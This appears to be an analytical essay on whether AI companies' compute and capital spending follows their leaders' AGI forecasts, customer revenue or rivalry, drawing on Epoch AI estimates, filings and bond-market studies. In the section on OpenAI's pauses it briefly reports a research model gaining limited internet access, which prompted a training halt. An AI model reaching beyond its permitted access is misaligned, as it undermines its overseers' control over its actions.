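If training runs kept growing fivefold while OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold, each new run would take up a larger share of the company's chips. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. In the best-documented case since then, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that a larger run would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong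 market pressure.

Final training runs account for a small part of a lab's spending on compute. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $2 billion of it on inference and $5 billion on research and development, according to AIgazine's summary of Epoch AI's estimates. The final runs of GPT-4.5 and the other models OpenAI released cost about $480 million, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's share from the likely size of its cluster, the length of the run and the price of chips, so the figure is approximate. But Epoch AI found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending before going public.

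The experiments help a lab decide whether a large run is worth the money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saying that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a large run. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

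A data center can also be far larger than any known training run requires. The largest known one, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, it could do

1.5 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day

and repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days. A company might want such a data center for a much larger run, but also for thousands of experiments or millions of customers.

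Total capital expenditure is a poor measure of belief in AGI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. But Epoch AI estimates that the five leading labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

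### Do the companies with the shortest timelines spend the most?

The table compares leaders' forecasts from 2024 to early 2026 with their companies' compute and spending. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Company | Forecast | Lab's compute, December 2025 | Spending |
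|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027 | 0.6 million | No comparable figure |
| Anthropic | Amodei: about 50% in one to three years | 1.2 million | Compute: about $40 billion a year at the rate of late 2026 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: "act as if" superintelligence is two to three years away | 1.0 million | Capital expenditure: $135–145 billion in 2026 |
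| OpenAI | Altman: AGI by January 2029 | 1.7 million | Compute: about $50 billion in 2026 |
| Google | Hassabis: 50% by the end of 2030 | 1.6 million | Capital expenditure: $195–205 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Suleyman: plausible by 2034 | No estimate | Capital expenditure: $170 billion in 2026 |
| Amazon | No well-known forecast | No estimate | Capital expenditure: $220 billion in 2026 |
| Apple | No well-known forecast | No estimate | Capital expenditure: about $13 billion in the year to September 2025 |

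Among the five labs with compute estimates, those with shorter timelines mostly had less compute, the opposite of what we would expect if belief in near AGI drove investment. This isn't strong evidence, because a random order would be at least this close to a complete reversal of the expected one about one time in fifteen. The forecasts also have different targets, and the compute estimates are uncertain, with Google DeepMind's ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

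Amazon has the largest budget of any company without a leader known for AGI forecasts. It builds data centers largely to rent them out, and part of what Anthropic pays for compute helps cover Amazon's and Google's costs. The spending figures therefore can't simply be added up or ranked. If Anthropic orders more compute because it expects AGI, the spending may appear in the accounts of a company whose leaders don't expect it.

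At Google and Microsoft, different people forecast AGI and set the budget. Hassabis makes forecasts at Google, but Pichai runs the company, and he justified Google's spending in 2024 by the danger of falling behind and the many other uses for data centers. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei make forecasts and also run their companies, so their budgets are a better test of whether timelines affect spending.

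Musk's xAI is the hardest case for the theory that beliefs about timelines drive spending. In January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. By May, xAI had agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Someone who expected to build such an AI within months would be unlikely to rent those chips to a competitor. But xAI was also expanding Colossus 2, and the rent could help pay for that expansion.

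Growth in compute spending matches companies' revenue growth better than it matches their leaders' AGI timelines. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's faster growth in spending could reflect Amodei's short timeline, but its revenue has also grown much faster than OpenAI's.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research and development alone, which exceeds that entire bill and so probably includes other costs. If $2.4 billion of the compute bill went on serving customers, research took about 73%, somewhat less than the 80% that Kahn's figures imply. Today's customers don't need that research,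 so it is the best sign in the accounts that Anthropic is spending because of AGI or its rivals, though it could also be an ordinary investment in next year's products.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute expense, down from 2.08 times in the second, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Excluding non-cash changes in the value of its notes and other financing, it lost about $1.4 billion on revenue of roughly $17 billion. With $131 billion in hand, it could have taken a far bigger loss if it had been certain that powerful AI was a year or two away. But it may have wanted to spend more and been unable to find the chips.

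Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman was right to buy compute early and that Anthropic will suffer for underestimating demand. In December 2025, Amodei had accused unnamed companies of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Yet Amodei's forecast was at least as bold as Altman's, so the two companies' budgets differed mainly because their leaders judged the financial risk differently.

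Fear of rivals hasn't led every rich company to join the AI race. Apple's 2025 annual report shows only about $13 billion of capital expenditure, and in January 2026 the company announced that its next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it can buy AI from someone else. This fits an explanation of AI spending based on customers, but Apple's leaders may simply doubt that AGI is near.

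### When leaders changed their dates

A better test is whether a company's spending changes after its leader's forecast does. Hassabis moved his forecast earlier at least twice in 2026. Google raised its planned capital expenditure from $175–185 billion in January to $195–205 billion in July, then left it unchanged in October, the month Hassabis said "two to three years". The July increase is consistent with a shorter timeline, but Amazon raised its planned spending by a similar proportion without a shorter timeline, and Google's cloud business was growing very fast. Higher prices may also explain some of the increase. Epoch AI reports that memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

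Long construction times make this test weak. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so most of the spending in 2026 follows from decisions in 2024 and 2025. If Hassabis's new date affects Google's plans, the effect should appear mainly in 2027 and 2028.

In February 2026, Altman gave an earlier date for superintelligence than he had before, while OpenAI was telling investors to expect less than half the compute spending he had announced the previous November. The two totals cover different periods, so this may not have been a real cut, but it wasn't the increase one would expect from a leader who had just begun to expect superintelligence sooner.

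In the second half of 2025, many people who follow AI moved their timelines later, but companies kept making larger commitments. In November, Altman announced OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments, and Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Both companies were betting on future customers, not just meeting existing demand, and belief in AGI could have made that bet more attractive.

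Meta provides the strongest evidence that timelines matter, because Zuckerberg explicitly tied its spending to an early date. Late in 2025, Meta made its frontier lab a much higher priority and signed large cloud computing contracts. But Meta was also behind its rivals, and Epoch AI describes its spending as an attempt to catch up. Fear of losing to those rivals would have led Meta to make the same purchases as expecting an early date.

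Companies can also cut planned spending for reasons unrelated to timelines or demand. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data center capacity. Someone who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that Microsoft had become less confident about AI.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. The Rundown AI reports that on August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much inference compute as the monitored activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained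 limited access to the internet.

Neither pause came after a forecast was moved to a later date. Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of the year appeared eight days after OpenAI disclosed the first pause. There is also no sign that OpenAI cut its chip orders. If it spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, compute for the eleven days of the second pause would cost about $1.5 billion. If half of that was for research, as in 2025, the pause left at most about $750 million of compute idle, and probably much less, because it covered only the most capable models.

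The pauses show that a lab can stop a training run for safety reasons while its competitors continue. This counts against the strongest version of the rivalry explanation, in which no company can ever risk stopping alone. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra between them. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of whether a company can stop alone.

### Is capital spending itself a forecast?

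Some people treat capital spending as a forecast of AGI, reasoning that companies wouldn't spend so much unless they expected something extraordinary. Sarma and colleagues call this the "market weight signal" and compare the current boom with the 1980s, when the most ambitious single AI project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received only about $500 million over a decade. When they wrote, large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. The four companies together have budgeted more than twice that for 2026.

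But Sarma and colleagues object that the companies that invest the most also tend to make the boldest predictions. A company's spending is then not independent evidence for its forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and thinks a leader is twice as likely to forecast it if it is coming by then as if it is not. The forecast should raise the probability to 46%. Counting the leader's spending as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to 63%, but if the leader is spending only because of the forecast, this counts the same opinion twice.

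Comparing companies complicates this objection, because Amazon spends the most although its leaders have made no famous forecast, and Musk makes the boldest forecast but has less compute. The objection applies best to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, where one person influences both the forecast and the spending. Spending at these companies is still evidence that their leaders believe their forecasts, though it doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

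Sarma and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. Companies may spend because they fear a rival would reach AGI first, even if they think this unlikely, and a few very rich companies may have no better use for their money.

Spending also reveals less than it seems to, because ordinary revenue could justify it. Suppose that the four companies' $730 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and that they want a 10% return. The equipment then has to earn

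$730 billion ÷ 3.79 ≈ $193 billion a year

after running costs, where 3.79 is the value today of receiving one dollar a year for five years. This is a great deal of money, but not the trillions that people expect from AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $105 billion in annualized revenue by August, as Epoch AI (2026) found. (One can't set the two figures directly against each other, because the labs have costs of their own and the four companies also sell to many other customers.)

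Shareholders seem less confident than executives. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its third-quarter results, as its advertising business had slowed. Alphabet kept its spending plans. If capital spending is treated as a forecast by executives, the fall in the share price can be treated as a forecast by shareholders, though of profits rather than AGI.

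*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data center plan. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of the chips it helps to make, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The 2.75-percentage-point difference is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise was worth to investors, because the protected debt is also repaid first. The lenders were forecasting that Anthropic would survive for five years, and they earn the same interest whether it builds powerful AI or only sells enough coding tools to pay its bills.

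### What bond markets imply

If investors expected AGI soon, interest rates should show it. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. The argument therefore works for both optimists and pessimists. In a simple version,

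real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where a real rate is one adjusted for inflation, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose that impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1. With growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 10%, the low end of what Amodei expects from AI, it is 11%.

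Even if investors saw only a 50% chance that growth would rise from 2% to 10% after three years, the same assumptions would give a ten-year real rate of about 5.4%. When Halperin and colleagues wrote, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that investors as a whole weren't expecting AGI within about thirty years, and that anyone who did expect it should think the market was wrong.

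In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had persuaded investors that explosive growth was coming, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi suggest investors lowered their expectations of growth, or saw less chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity.

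This is weak evidence about AGI, because there were few major releases and other news affects bonds too. A release can also disappoint investors who had expected a better model. Both studies predate the fast progress of 2026. A rise in rates since then wouldn't necessarily show belief in AGI either, because AI companies now borrow heavily, and more borrowing can push up rates even if nobody expects AGI. Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

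The bond evidence weakens the claim that investors across financial markets have accepted company leaders' dates for AGI. Bond investors could doubt that AGI was near while technology companies built data centers for customers they expected to have whether or not it was.

### Which explanation fits best?

Customer demand fits the 2026 spending record best. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months, faster than either company's compute spending. Chip rental prices rose when they would normally have fallen. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even with record capital expenditure, there wasn't enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute, and xAI rented out chips instead of using them all for training.

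The case is weaker for 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments many times larger than their revenue. Those commitments required a belief in rapid growth, though not necessarily in AGI. Rivalry probably explains why several companies made them at about the same time, and why Meta tried so hard to catch up. Expecting AGI soon may well have made Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei more willing to take the risk, but it's hard to find a purchase that only this expectation can explain.

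This may change as the labs grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. After five years they would have about 80% of the total. They could then keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did, which would require capital expenditure to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Ordinary demand could no longer justify such spending, so a company that still tried to expand that fast would show that it really believed in something like AGI.

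Better data could help distinguish between the explanations sooner. Labs could publish how they divide their compute each month between final training runs, experiments and inference. If a leader's AGI forecast moved earlier and research took a larger share of compute while revenue stayed on trend, that would be good evidence that timelines matter. Anthropic could also say what it used its $5 billion of short-term compute for. A company rushing to serve customers would use chips differently from one that expected AGI within months, though both might pay extra for them.

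Budget documents would be even better evidence of whether timelines affect spending. A company planning future data centers might calculate how much it would buy if AGI arrived in 2028, 2035 or never. If those amounts were nearly the same, timelines would have little effect on the company's spending, regardless of what its leader said in interviews.

Future events may also test whether timelines affect spending. If customer spending stopped growing but leaders still predicted early AGI, continued growth in research budgets would suggest that they were motivated by belief in AGI or fear of rivals. An enforceable agreement to limit training could then help separate those two motives, since it would remove much of the fear of falling behind. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI while revenue keeps growing, Anthropic's orders for the following years will show how much its forecast mattered.
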